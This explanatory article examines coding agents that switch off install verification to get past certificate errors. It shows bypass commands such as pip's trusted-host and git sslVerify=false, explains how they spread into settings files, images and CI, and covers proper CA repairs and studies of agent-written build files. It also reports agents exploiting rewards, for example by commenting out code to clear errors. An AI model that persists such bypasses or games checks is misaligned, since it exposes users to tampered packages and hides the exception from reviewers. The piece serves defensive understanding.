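# When a coding agent's install workaround persists: verification switched off in configuration files, Dockerfiles and CI pipelines

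## What install checks protect, and what makes switching one off last

Most software projects consist largely of other people's code, which developers download with a package manager such as pip for Python, npm for JavaScript, or apt for Debian and Ubuntu. Before using a download, these tools can check that it came from the right server and that nobody has altered it. These checks are called install verification. When one fails, the install usually stops, along with any work that depends on it.

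A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a software task, runs into the same failures as a developer and can get around them in the same ways. A one-off bypass skips the check for a single command. A persistent bypass stores the exception in a settings file, container image or build pipeline, where it continues to apply after the task ends. The two may differ by only a few words of text, and how much their effects differ depends on which check is off and whose downloads the setting affects.

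### Certificates, hashes and signatures

Certificate verification comes first, when the tool opens an encrypted (TLS) connection. The server presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. The tool accepts the certificate only if the signature on it traces back to a certificate authority (CA) in its trust store, the list of CAs it already trusts. A CA is an organisation or company system that vouches for servers in this way. According to pip's *HTTPS Certificates*, the check is meant to prevent man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone on the route between the two ends poses as the server. Anybody can copy the pages of PyPI, the public index from which pip installs by default, but it is much harder to get a trusted CA to sign a certificate in PyPI's name. The check covers only the server's identity, so pip will still download a malicious package if PyPI itself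 is offering one.

An integrity hash is a fingerprint of a file's contents. If someone alters the file, it no longer matches the hash, provided that the hash came from somewhere the attacker could not reach. PyPI attaches a hash to each download link and pip compares it with the file, but pip's *Secure installs* describes this as protection only against corrupted downloads, because the hash comes from the same remote source as the file. The 2018 npm blog post *new pgp machinery* describes how someone who has placed a proxy between a user and the registry can build a poisoned archive, compute its hash and send both, so that the client finds a match.

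A project can also keep hashes locally. A Python requirements file can hold one for each package, and npm's *package-lock.json*, which lists exact package versions, has an integrity field for the same purpose. According to pip's documentation, local hashes protect an install even if an attacker has compromised PyPI or the certificate chain. In pip, though, they are optional, and someone has to record them first. One convenient method in the documentation is to run an install with hash checking required and copy the hashes that pip reports for the files it fetched. If certificate verification is off during that run, the project can end up with the hash of a tampered file, and later hash checks will accept that file and reject the real one.

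A package signature closes part of this gap. The npm registry signs a string made of the package's name, version and integrity hash, so an attacker who swaps the archive and recomputes the hash still lacks the key to sign the result. According to the 2018 post, a valid signature rules out a middleman, but users still have to trust the registry itself. Someone also has to run the check. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* gives a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to run after installing, when the packages are already on the machine. apt, by contrast, verifies a signed package list by default. PyPI used to accept signatures from package authors but dropped the feature. *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* explains that hardly anyone used it, and that nearly two thirds of the signatures uploaded in the preceding year came from keys that nobody could meaningfully validate.

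An ordinary `pip install` with no local hashes relies almost entirely on certificate verification. This check is on by default and stops tampering along the route, so pip's own page on secure installs is a little too sweeping when it says that pip makes no checks against remote tampering by default. The page also says that installing involves running arbitrary code from the packages. With verification off, an altered package can run with the developer's own permissions as soon as pip installs it.

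Bypassing one check does far less harm when another is still on and relies on information the attacker cannot change. For example, older pip documentation suggested a way to install a helper package on a machine where certificates did not yet work. The user would skip certificate verification with a flag and turn on hash checking for that package. This was reasonable because pip would accept only a file with the expected hash, whatever the network delivered.

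Install verification protects against a file being changed or replaced between its publisher and its user. It doesn't catch a bad release that the publisher's own process sends out, because the file comes from the right server and has the right hash. *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* describes how attackers compromised two popular Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, in 2026 through a third-party component in the projects' automated workflows. Delay is a better defence against such attacks. *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"* recommends making pip wait before it installs new releases, on the ground that defenders detect and remove the vast majority of malicious uploads within hours.

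### A certificate error behind a company proxy

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add `requests`, a common Python library, to a project on a company network. The company runs an inspecting proxy, an intentional man in the middle that decrypts outgoing traffic, examines it, and re-encrypts it using a certificate signed by the company's own certificate authority (CA). If that CA is not in pip's trust store, pip rejects the proxy's certificate as it would an attacker's, and the install fails.

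Pip's certificate error is easy to misread. *What's new in pip 24.2* (ichard26, 2024), written by a pip maintainer, shows a typical example. It has five retry warnings, then a line about a problem confirming the certificate, and finally a statement that pip found no matching distribution. Somebody who reads only the last line will conclude that the package does not exist.

For years this happened even on machines that the company had set up correctly, because pip used its own list of CAs instead of the system's, so it failed where browsers worked. Since version 24.2, released in July 2024, pip also uses the system's trust store if it runs on Python 3.10 or later. A company laptop with the company's CA installed should no longer have the problem. It is now more likely to occur when the agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container's trust store comes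 from a public image, which doesn't include the company's CA. Adding the CA there would fix the problem and leave the check on.

The agent may instead tell pip to stop checking:

`pip install --trusted-host pypi.org --trusted-host files.pythonhosted.org requests`

The first name is the index and the second is the server that holds the files. pip's reference says the option marks a host as trusted "even though it does not have valid or any HTTPS", which means that it permits unencrypted connections too. The install now works. It would also work if the agent put the same two names in pip's settings file:

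```
[global]
trusted-host =
    pypi.org
    files.pythonhosted.org
```

The agent could also write the exception into the project. The Python package manager uv has an `allow-insecure-host` setting that can go in `pyproject.toml`, a file developers normally commit to the shared repository. Astral, the company that makes uv, advises using the setting with caution and only in trusted environments. But a committed file is copied along with the project, and whoever adds the setting can't control which environments it ends up in.

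| Where the exception is | Duration | Scope | Visibility to the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag on one command | That command | One install on one machine | Plain in the command and in the agent's log |
| A developer's pip settings file | Until somebody deletes the lines | Every project in which that user runs pip on that machine | Outside the repository, so code review never shows it |
| A committed project file | Until somebody removes the line and every copy is up to date | Everyone who installs the project with uv, build machines included | Appears once, in the change that adds it |

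A settings file can have a wider or narrower scope than the middle row suggests. pip's *Configuration* lists settings files at three levels: the whole system, one user and one Python environment. An agent with administrator rights can write to any of them. If the agent works in a disposable container, a settings file there disappears with the container unless something copies it into the image.

A committed file reaches the most people, but it is easier to catch than a personal settings file because a reviewer sees the line being added. The personal file affects one person and may go unnoticed for years. Once it is in place, `pip install requests` looks normal and the output reveals little. pip suppresses the warning its networking library would otherwise raise about unverified connections, and a comment in pip's source code gives `--trusted-host` as the reason. The original error is gone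 too. It was the only sign that the company's CA was missing, and a real attack would have produced the same kind of error.

A one-off bypass leaves no setting behind, but it still has a small lasting effect. The package stays installed, and pip may keep a copy of the download. A test in pip 20.3.4 confirms that caching remains on for trusted hosts, so a later install with verification switched on might reuse a file that pip fetched without it.

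### Counting unverified installs

A simple product captures the difference in duration and scope:

unverified installs = machines × installs per machine per day × days

These figures are illustrative, not measured. Running one command with the flag results in one unverified install. Putting the setting in a developer's settings file results in 450, at 5 installs a day for 90 days. If 20 developers work from a committed file with that setting, at the same rate for the same time, the total is 9,000.

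The count is rough. It could be too low, because one install often fetches a dozen packages, including dependencies, and build machines can install far more often than people do. Pip also serves some requests from its cache without using the network, which would lower the count. Turning the count into a probability of harm would mean multiplying it by the chance that an attacker is in position during any given install, which is surely tiny and very hard to estimate. But if that chance is the same for every install, the expected number of tampered installs is 9,000 times as high with the committed file as with the flag, however small the chance is.

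The risk of skipping verification probably isn't the same for every install. The agent used the flag once, on an office network, but a setting saved in a laptop's configuration file still applies when the developer works from home, a hotel or a conference. The company's proxy was the only reason for the exception, and connections from those places may not go through it.

### What an attacker needs

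An attacker has to control part of the network path to exploit a missing certificate check, so nearly all of those 9,000 installs would deliver exactly the file that PyPI sent. One can object on these grounds that all this rarely matters.

To get into this position, an attacker must control either a device that carries the victim's traffic, such as a Wi-Fi access point, router or firewall, or the answers to the victim's DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name like `pypi.org` into a network address. In the pip case, pip then looks up the index and gets the address of the attacker's machine, which presents a certificate the attacker made themselves. Normally pip would stop there, but because the host is marked as trusted, it continues and receives a package list that includes a hash for the attacker's version of `requests`. The file matches the hash, so pip installs it.

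Attackers have used this position to tamper with software updates. In August 2024 the security company Volexity described infections it had investigated in mid-2023 on macOS and Windows machines at several organisations. A group it calls StormBamboo had compromised an internet service provider and was altering DNS answers for the addresses that certain programs used to update themselves. A media player called 5KPlayer, for instance, checked for a new version of one of its components at every start by fetching a text file over plain HTTP. The attackers returned a forged file that pointed to their own package, which the player downloaded and ran without the user clicking anything. Volexity at first suspected the victim's firewall, but the tampering stopped when the provider rebooted equipment and took parts of its network offline.

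Plain HTTP uses no certificates, so the programs could not verify which server had answered, and they did not properly validate the installers' signatures either. A pip install with `--trusted-host` and no local hashes is in much the same state. Its connection may be encrypted, but pip does not verify the server's identity or check a signature on the download.

The network between a developer and the company gateway is not safe by default either. In an earlier intrusion, Volexity found malware on a Sophos firewall at the edge of a victim's network that was built to falsify DNS answers. An inspecting proxy often sits in the same place. If an attacker took over the proxy and the company's signing key, certificate verification would pass even on a correctly configured machine, and only a local hash or a signature could reveal that a download had been altered.

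The compromise of Notepad++, a text editor for Windows, is a warning about those other two checks. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a bulletin from a French security response team, reproduces the developer's statements about the attack. From June 2025, attackers redirected selected users' update traffic from inside the systems of the company that hosted the editor's website. They lost access to the server on 2 September but kept credentials for internal services until 2 December, which could have let them continue redirecting some requests. A security expert who studied the incident estimated that the attack ended on 10 November.

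Here the update address already used HTTPS. The attackers were on the legitimate server's side of the connection, so certificate verification would probably not have stopped them. NVD's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that before version 8.8.9 the updater did not cryptographically verify the update information or the installers. Version 8.8.9 added a check of the installer's signature, and the developer planned to enforce a signature on the update server's reply from version 8.9.2.

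The two cases show that attackers can reach this position and hold it for a long time, five or six months with Notepad++. An agent's single unverified command is exposed only if it happens to run during such a campaign, whereas a settings file that stays in place for 90 days exposes every install made while the two overlap. Neither case involved a package manager with a bypass in its settings, and the cases don't show how often such attacks occur. Both groups also chose their victims, so a small firm with nothing that a state-backed group wants has less to fear from them than a ministry or a defence supplier.

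## Diagnosing a failed install and fixing its cause

A missing company CA is one of several possible causes of a certificate error. Finding the cause takes a few commands, and most can be fixed with verification left on.

### Reading the error

To diagnose a failed install, you need to know which host failed and why. The first line that mentions SSL or a certificate is the place to look, because pip's closing line about a missing distribution contains neither detail. Many tools pass on error messages from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. "Unable to get local issuer certificate" and "self-signed certificate in certificate chain" usually mean that the certificate traces back to an authority the tool doesn't know. Date problems give "certificate has expired" or "certificate is not yet valid". If the certificate is for a different host, git reports both names. In an example from *Dealing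 with misconfigured https repositories*, the certificate belongs to `www.example.com`, but the user asked for `git.example.com`.

Sometimes the error message doesn't include a reason. In ichard26's sample of a pip failure on a company network, the underlying error is just "unknown error". Pip 26.2 has more informative messages for some network failures, according to the *Announcement* (2026) from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, but older versions are still common in container images.

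It then helps to try another host. Microsoft's *SSL / TLS issues*, a help page for the company's package manager APM, distinguishes three cases. An inspecting proxy affects every HTTPS host. When a self-hosted server uses an internal CA, connections to that server fail but public sites work. The third case is a fault in the certificate itself, which the page suggests confirming by running `curl -v` against the host from the same shell.

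Curl usually relies on the system's trust store, so it rejects even a valid certificate if the company's CA is missing there. A failed curl test therefore doesn't show that the certificate is bad. A successful test is more informative, because it suggests that the system accepts the certificate and the failing tool is using a different list of trusted CAs. The test has to run where the install failed. If the agent works in a container, a successful test on the developer's laptop proves very little.

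### What the certificate chain shows

A server normally sends its own certificate and one or more intermediate certificates, each signed by the next authority up. The chain should lead to a root certificate in the trust store. OpenSSL's command-line program prints what the server sent:

`openssl s_client -connect pypi.org:443 -servername pypi.org -showcerts </dev/null`

Behind an inspecting proxy at an invented company, the relevant lines might be:

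```
0 s:CN=pypi.org
  i:O=Example Corp, CN=Example Corp Inspection CA
1 s:O=Example Corp, CN=Example Corp Inspection CA
  i:O=Example Corp, CN=Example Corp Root CA
Verify return code: 20 (unable to get local issuer certificate)
```

The letter `s` marks the subject, the name a certificate belongs to, and `i` marks the issuer that signed it. Example Corp does not run PyPI, so something on the route has replaced PyPI's certificate. It is probably the company's proxy, but the issuer's name doesn't prove that, because anyone can create a certificate authority called Example Corp.

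This command connects directly unless the user adds `-proxy host:port`, even where pip goes through a proxy named in an environment variable. It also doesn't compare host names unless the user adds `-verify_hostname pypi.org`. A second command prints the dates and the accepted host names, which one can compare with the machine's own date from `date -u`:

```
openssl s_client -connect pypi.org:443 -servername pypi.org </dev/null 2>/dev/null |
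  openssl x509 -noout -issuer -dates -ext subjectAltName
```

| Cause | What the chain and the machine show | Repair that keeps the check on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting proxy | Unrelated public sites all have the same company issuer | Add the company's CA |
| Private registry with an internal CA | Only that host has a company issuer | Add that CA, for that host alone if the tool allows it |
| Expired certificate | The end date has passed and the machine's clock is right | The server's owner renews it |
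| Wrong host name | The requested name is not among the accepted names | Correct the address, or have the owner reissue the certificate |
| Wrong clock | The certificate is valid today, but the machine has another date | Set the clock |
| Image without CA certificates | An ordinary public issuer, yet every host fails | Install the CA package |
| Missing intermediate | The server sends only its own certificate | The server's owner adds the intermediate |

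Adding a CA fixes a verification error only when the cause is an unknown authority. If the certificate has expired or has the wrong name, the server's owner usually has to correct it.

A wrong clock is easy to mistake for an expired certificate. A virtual machine that resumes from an old snapshot may run months behind, so certificates issued since the snapshot appear not to be valid yet. Since March 2026, public CAs can issue certificates for at most 200 days, so a clock that is off by only months can cause failures.

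Minimal container images often leave out the CA package to save space. Git may then report `server certificate verification failed. CAfile: none`, while pip in the same container works because it comes with its own CA certificates. On Debian, `apt-get update && apt-get install ca-certificates` normally still works without the missing certificates, because Debian's usual package sources use plain HTTP and apt checks the signature on the package list.

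### Why the browser works when the tool does not

Companies normally install their CA in the operating system's trust store, where browsers can use it. Many developer tools have their own lists of trusted CAs, often copied from the one Mozilla maintains for Firefox. Node.js, the program that runs npm, uses such a list and does not read the system's store by default. The same is true of uv, according to Astral's *TLS certificates*.

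Bundled certificate lists are useful because they work even if the system's own certificates are missing or badly set up. As ichard26 recounts, pip began supporting system certificates on Unix in 2015, but its developers withdrew the change because no major Linux distribution had a working OpenSSL configuration. Pip now uses the system's store again but keeps certifi, its bundled copy of Mozilla's list, as a fallback. LWN's *pip 26.1 released* (2026) reports that pip 26.1 dropped support for Python 3.9, so the Python 3.10 requirement for system certificates matters only on older installations.

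Linux distributions also change how Python tools find certificates. Debian's *testing changelog* (2026) mentions a patch that makes certifi use the system's certificate file. A Python program from Debian's packages may therefore accept the company's CA while the same program from PyPI rejects it. SUSE patches pip 26.0 to log a warning and continue without the system store if certifi's certificate file is missing. On macOS, Python from python.org has no root certificates set up until the user runs `Install Certificates.command`, so a Python script can fail on a machine where pip works.

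A single install can involve more than one trust store. npm may download a package successfully and then run its install script, which uses another program to fetch a compiled component. *Configuring CA Certificates*, from the makers of the website framework Gatsby, describes certificate errors like this with plugins that contain native modules. It says the certificate may have to be added to the settings of npm, yarn and Node separately. An install can therefore still fail after npm's settings have been correctly fixed.

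### Adding the authority, tool by tool

Microsoft recommends adding the CA to the operating system's store as the most durable fix. On Debian and Ubuntu, an administrator copies the CA certificate to `/usr/local/share/ca-certificates/`, with a filename ending in `.crt`, and runs `update-ca-certificates`. On Red Hat systems, the directory is `/etc/pki/ca-trust/source/anchors/` and the command is `update-ca-trust`. Tools that read the system's store then need no further configuration. Other tools need their own setting, and some of these settings replace the tool's default list of trusted CAs instead of adding to it.

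| Tool | CAs it accepts by default | Setting that brings in the company's CA | Effect on the default list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip 24.2 or later | certifi plus the system store | None if the CA is in the system store; otherwise `cert` in the settings file, `--cert` or `PIP_CERT` | `cert` replaces it |
| uv | Its bundled list | `system-certs = true` in `uv.toml`, or `UV_SYSTEM_CERTS=true` | Uses the system store instead |
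| uv, with a CA file | Its bundled list | `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces it |
| npm | Node's list | `cafile` in `.npmrc` | Replaces it |
| Node.js | Its bundled list | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` | Adds to it |
| Node.js 22.19, 24.6 or later | Its bundled list | `NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA=1` | Adds the system store |
| git | Usually the system store | `http.sslCAInfo` or `GIT_SSL_CAINFO` | Replaces it |
| conda | Its own list | `ssl_verify` with the path of a CA file | Replaces it |
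| conda 23.9 or later, on Python 3.10 or later | Its own list | `ssl_verify: truststore` | Uses the system store instead |

Replacing the list of trusted authorities can break connections that worked before. In *adding self signed ssl certificate without disabling authority signed ones*, a developer sets git's `http.sslCAInfo` to the certificate of a company server. Git can then pull from that server but no longer from GitHub, because the file contains no public authorities. The new error, "unable to get local issuer certificate", can easily be mistaken for a problem with the company's certificate. Behind a proxy that re-signs all traffic, the mistake may not cause an error until the laptop leaves the office or the proxy passes a site's traffic through without re-signing it.

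One solution is a bundle, a single file that contains both the public CAs and the company's. For git, a setting limited to one host also works and leaves other connections alone:

`git config --global http.https://github.example.com/.sslCAInfo /path/to/internal-ca.pem`

Git for Windows ignores `http.sslCAInfo` by default when it uses schannel, the encryption system built into Windows. According to Git's documentation, this is because the file would override the Windows Certificate Store. The company's CA should go into the Windows store instead. With uv, a mistyped path in `SSL_CERT_FILE` leaves no trusted CAs, so every connection fails. This is safe, but the cause may take a while to find.

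According to npm's *Config*, giving npm a specific CA makes it trust "only that specific signing authority". A user in *Build support for 'additional' CA certs* complains that the alternatives are to set an environment variable for every command or to maintain npm's full list of CAs. `NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA` is now the better option where the Node version supports it, because it leaves no list to maintain and install scripts that run in Node inherit it. It won't help npm if `cafile` is also set, because Node then uses only the CAs in that file.

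A copied CA file can also go out of date. Some inspecting proxies change their root certificates regularly and send the new ones to each machine's system store. A bundle copied before the change then stops working, even if nobody has touched the configuration. Truststore, the library pip uses to read the system store, lists automatic updates and management by an IT team among the advantages of system stores.

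### Why this setting should persist, and what it costs

A CA setting should stay in place after the task, because it keeps certificate verification on and spares the next developer or agent the same error and the same reason to bypass it. But a CA in the system's store can sign certificates for any site, so whoever holds its private key can pose as PyPI, GitHub or a bank to every program that uses that store.

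A company laptop already trusts the company's CA for any site, so copying that CA into a container on the same laptop adds little risk. Trusting a CA that broadly is harder to justify when only one private registry needs it. A narrower setting, such as git's per-host option or npm's `cafile`, limits where that registry's CA is trusted.

The CA file has to be genuine, because trusting a false one could be worse than the bypass. `openssl s_client -showcerts` prints certificates in the format that trust stores accept. An agent could save the top certificate as a trusted authority without checking who sent it, and see the install succeed. If an attacker sent it, the machine might now trust the attacker for every site, whereas the `trusted-host` lines for PyPI expose two hosts.

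So the root certificate file must come through a channel that doesn't depend on the failing connection. Microsoft advises asking the IT or platform team for it, and not exporting it from a browser unless that is the company's documented procedure, because the exported file may contain an intermediate certificate instead of the root. conda's *Using non-standard certificates* and SSLInsights' *Python pip SSL Certificate_Verify_Failed Error* both suggest exporting it from the browser. That can be reasonable if the browser opens the site without a warning, because the root then comes from a store the machine already trusts. Exporting a certificate the browser has rejected is the same mistake as saving one from `s_client`.

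An agent may not need to ask anyone. The CA might already be in the laptop's system store, in the company's standard container image or in a file named by `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`. It should still show the user which certificate it means to add, along with the fingerprint, so that the user can compare it with the one IT has published:

`openssl x509 -in company-ca.crt -noout -subject -dates -fingerprint -sha256`

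### When no repair is possible in time

IT may take a day to supply the file, or the owner of an expired certificate may be away. The simplest answer is often to download the package on a machine where verification works and copy it over, which needs no exception. If that isn't possible, a one-off bypass can be tolerable under fairly strict conditions.

A workaround that turns off verification should apply to only one command. conda's *Disabling SSL verification* first tells users to set up the proxy's certificates. It recommends that anyone who instead sets the variable `SSL_NO_VERIFY` unset it immediately, because other tools may recognise it. On Linux and macOS, putting the variable at the start of a command limits it to that command. In git, `git -c http.sslVerify=false clone` affects one command, whereas `git clone -c http.sslVerify=false` also saves the setting in the new repository.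 *Dealing with misconfigured https repositories* starts with the one-command form but then, to save typing, defines an alias that uses the form that saves the setting.

The exception should also name only the hosts the command needs, and nothing else should run in the same session. Ubuntu's *USN-8344-2* describes a flaw in some pip versions that made later requests to a host skip verification after one unverified request to it.

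The agent should check every downloaded file against a hash that did not come over the same unverified connection. Project pages on PyPI list a SHA-256 hash for each file in a release. A person can read the hash there over another network, or take it from a lock file that a colleague made on a machine with verification on. For a git clone, the full commit ID can serve the same purpose.

Hashes protect only what the agent downloads. Microsoft warns that someone on an unverified connection may capture the tokens a user sends, so a private registry that needs a password or token is a poor candidate for an exception, and so is a `git push`. The agent must also tell the user what it skipped, for which hosts, where the hashes came from and what remains broken. If it can't meet these conditions, it should stop and report the failed install, because a missing package is much easier for the user to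 deal with than an altered one that nobody knows about.

### The pip commands in full

Suppose the agent from the earlier example is working as administrator in a Debian-based container, with pip 24.2 or later and a CA file from the IT department. Once the user has confirmed the fingerprint, the repair is:

```
cp company-ca.crt /usr/local/share/ca-certificates/
update-ca-certificates
python -m pip install requests
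```

The second command should report that it added one certificate. The change lasts only as long as the container, so a permanent fix requires supplying the CA when the image is built.

Without administrator rights, the agent can make a bundle and save its path in pip's settings:

```
cat /etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt company-ca.crt > "$HOME/company-bundle.pem"
python -m pip config set global.cert "$HOME/company-bundle.pem"
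```

Despite the word "global", pip writes this to the current user's settings file by default. The word means the setting applies to all pip commands.

A successful install does not by itself prove that the repair worked. If an earlier attempt left a `trusted-host` line behind, pip will accept any certificate from that host, so the agent should look for one with `python -m pip config list`. The cache can mislead too. Since version 26.2, pip may reuse PyPI's index pages for up to ten minutes, which could include pages it fetched during a bypass. This command forces a fresh download:

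`python -m pip download --no-deps --no-cache-dir --dest /tmp/check requests`

If the CA file is unavailable and the install can't wait, someone can put the word `requests` in a file called `requirements.in` on a machine where verification works, with the same Python version, and record the hashes there:

`uv pip compile requirements.in --generate-hashes -o requirements.lock`

The agent copies the resulting file into the container by a route that doesn't use the unverified connection and runs:

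```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
  --trusted-host pypi.org --trusted-host files.pythonhosted.org \
  -r requirements.lock
```

With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses any listed package or dependency that has no matching hash. Pip turns this mode on automatically when it finds a hash in the requirements file, but version 26.2 added an option to prevent that, so passing the flag explicitly is safer. The `--only-binary` option stops pip from building packages from source, because a build could download tools that the hashes don't cover. Afterwards the agent reports that it installed `requests` and its dependencies with certificate verification off for two hosts, and that all the files matched the recorded hashes. It also warns that the next ordinary install will fail until somebody adds the company's CA.

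## Why agents write the bypass into a file, and what has been measured

An agent behind an inspecting proxy can repair the install only if it has the company's CA file. To bypass the certificate check, it needs two host names, which appear in pip's error messages. This difference may be enough to explain why an agent skips the check, but not why it would save the bypass in a file when a command-line flag is enough to install the package.

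### From a flag to a file

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in AI-assisted programming, describes the loop in which coding agents work. The system runs builds and tests and feeds error messages and logs back to the model, which revises its work and tries again. An install failure therefore recurs until a change removes it or the agent gives up.

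A flag suppresses the certificate error for only one command. Suppose the agent has installed `requests` with `--trusted-host` and now runs the project's tests with tox, which creates its own Python environment and starts pip inside it. The flag doesn't reach that second pip, which fails with the same error. (pip does apply the flag to build tools that it fetches itself.) Setup scripts and makefiles cause the same problem. The agent could add the flag to each of them, but it would then be writing the bypass into a file, probably a committed one.

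An environment variable such as `PIP_TRUSTED_HOST`, which pip reads, applies more widely because programs started from the same shell normally inherit it. Some agents, though, run each command in a new shell, where the variable is no longer set. Docker also starts a new shell for each `RUN` line in a Dockerfile, and by default an image build uses neither the variables nor the pip settings of the machine it runs on.

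| Where the exception is | Same command again | A script or test runner that starts pip | A command in a new shell | An image build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on the command | Fails unless the agent repeats the flag | Fails | Fails unless the agent repeats the flag | Fails unless the flag is in the Dockerfile |
| Exported variable | Passes | Usually passes | Fails | Fails |
| User's pip settings file | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
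| Variable or settings file written into the image | Passes inside the image | Passes inside the image | Passes inside the image | Passes from that line on |

An agent that keeps trying until everything passes will tend to move down this table. It can do so without planning for the bypass to last, because the user's settings file is the first place where one change fixes the install, the test run and later sessions. The image then needs its own copy of the setting. This sequence is an inference from how the tools work, and an agent may well go straight to the settings file because it expects the flag to be too narrow.

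The proper repair is usually a stored setting too. If an agent has the company's CA file, `pip config set global.cert` makes every retry pass, just as `trusted-host` does, so the agent has the same reason to save it. A company that installs its CA on the machines and images where agents work removes most of the reason for a bypass, which probably does more good than a rule against `trusted-host`.

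### What human advice and training might contribute

People save exceptions to files too, as with the git alias that stores one to reduce typing. pip makes this easy because nearly every long command-line option can also be set in its configuration file, and uv's exception is also a documented setting. Saving the exception is a bad choice, but an understandable one for someone who installs packages all day behind a badly configured proxy.

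Language models learn from public text and code, which include plenty of this advice, so agents may have learned from people to save exceptions. This is an inference, and confirming it for a particular agent would require examining its training data or running an experiment that changed that data.

AI companies also train coding models by rewarding them when a build or a test suite passes. If the reward depends only on the final result, a saved bypass gets the same reward as a proper repair, and more than a flag that lets the next step fail. This too is an inference, and it assumes that models encountered certificate errors during training. Many training environments may have their packages installed in advance, in which case there would have been no bypass to reward.

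Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, offer some support for the reward explanation. They confirmed 547 failures of AI coding tools among 16,586 GitHub issues and attributed 122 of them partly to "reward exploitation", meaning that an agent used a shortcut to clear an error or a failing test. One agent, asked to resolve type mismatches, commented out the code instead. But bug reports show only what an agent did, not what was rewarded during training, and people with deadlines take this kind of shortcut too.

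### How often people leave the check out

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2020) measured something close to a persistent bypass in scripts for Ansible and Chef, two tools that set up servers automatically. Their paper, *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts*, looks for "security smells", patterns in a script that suggest a weakness. One of these, "no integrity check", covers scripts that download something without checking its hash or signature. Their first example, a script from the cloud project OpenStack, installs the nginx web server with `gpgcheck` set to `no`, so the package manager yum skips the signature check every time the script runs.

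The team's detector reported 208 cases in 14,253 Ansible scripts and 2,381 in 36,070 Chef scripts. The Chef figure is probably much too high. Saavedra and Ferreira (2022), in *GLITCH*, tested the same detector on hand-labelled Chef scripts and found that only 20% of its reports of this smell were correct, although the sample contained six real cases. On 70,939 other Chef scripts, it reported 1,662 cases, while their own detector reported 304.

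Saavedra and Ferreira reported at least one case in 0.9% of 108,509 Ansible scripts and 0.4% of the Chef scripts. The Ansible figure is less reliable. The hand-labelled Ansible scripts contained only one real case, and the detector missed it because it didn't look for downloaded files ending in `.yml`.

About one script in a hundred, or somewhat fewer, downloads something with no integrity check. That is a rough upper limit on how often people switch the check off, because the count includes scripts that never had a hash. It leaves out disabled certificate verification, such as Ansible's `validate_certs: no`, which doesn't count as this smell. The figure is also hard to compare with how an agent behaves when an install fails, since most people who wrote these scripts may never have seen a check fail.

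Rahman and colleagues also posted bug reports for 1,000 randomly selected smells, covering all types. Maintainers answered 94 and agreed with 65 of those. The others may have disagreed or abandoned their projects, but the low response rate suggests that a bad line can stay in a repository for a long time even after someone has pointed it out.

### What agents put into build and infrastructure files

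In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) studied 387 pull requests that five coding agents had written. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. They ran a smell detector on 945 build files before and after each change and compared the results.

In most files (824), the detector found no smells before or after the agent's change. In the 100 of these that were checked, the agent had usually made a simple change, such as updating a version number. Agents introduced 364 new smells across 66 files (7%), an average of more than five per file, and removed smells from 31 files.

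Few of those smells involve install verification. The most common, with 97 cases, was a wildcard in a version number, which lets a build pick up a different release each time. The category closest to a bypass is insecure URLs, where the agents introduced two cases and removed two. The detector has no category for a disabled install check, so it could count a file with a bypass as clean. The study also covers only the build tools Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make, leaving out pip and npm settings, Dockerfiles and CI pipelines, where one would look first for a bypass.

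The differences between agents are large but need careful interpretation. GitHub's Copilot introduced 226 smells across 266 files, while OpenAI's Codex introduced only 53 across 326. Anthropic's Claude Code introduced none, but only three of its files were counted. An agent that added smells to half the files it touched would still have a one-in-eight chance of adding none to three files.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers a far larger set of 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. These change files that describe servers, networks and access rights for tools such as Terraform and Ansible. The researchers matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. All of the matched pull requests changed Terraform files for Amazon's cloud. Agents introduced smells in 10.4% of cases and people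 in 10.3%.

The comparison is careful, but the smells it covers concern wasted resources and upkeep, such as oversized machines and logs that nobody deletes. An agent could be as good as a person at choosing machine sizes and still be much more likely to turn off a signature check. The dataset may be more useful here than the result. It includes 51,444 pull requests that change Ansible files, labeled by whether a human or an agent wrote them, so running Saavedra and Ferreira's detector on them would directly compare how often each omits integrity checks.

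### Who looks at the change

A bypass in a committed file is visible to anyone who reads the change. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) measured how often someone other than a change's author leaves a sign of having read it. From two datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, they selected merged pull requests that change application code and deployment files together, limited to June and July 2025 and to repositories with more than 100 stars. Deployment files include CI pipelines and Dockerfiles. Pipelines are by far the most common, appearing in more than 70% of such pull requests by agents.

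They then matched each of these with a pull request of similar size that changed only application code. When an agent wrote the pull request, its match also had to come from the same agent. The table gives the share that merged without a review or comment from any other person.

| Author and dataset | Matched pairs | Application code only | Application code and deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|
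| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Humans, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Agent pull requests did not reliably get more outside review when they included deployment files. When these files were present, the share without outside review fell slightly in AIDev and rose in MOSAIC-3M. The rise is based on 80 pairs and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it may be due to chance. The difference between agents and people is less likely to be due to chance, at least in MOSAIC-3M, where 45 of 80 agent pull requests with deployment files had no outside review, compared with 15 of 79 human ones.

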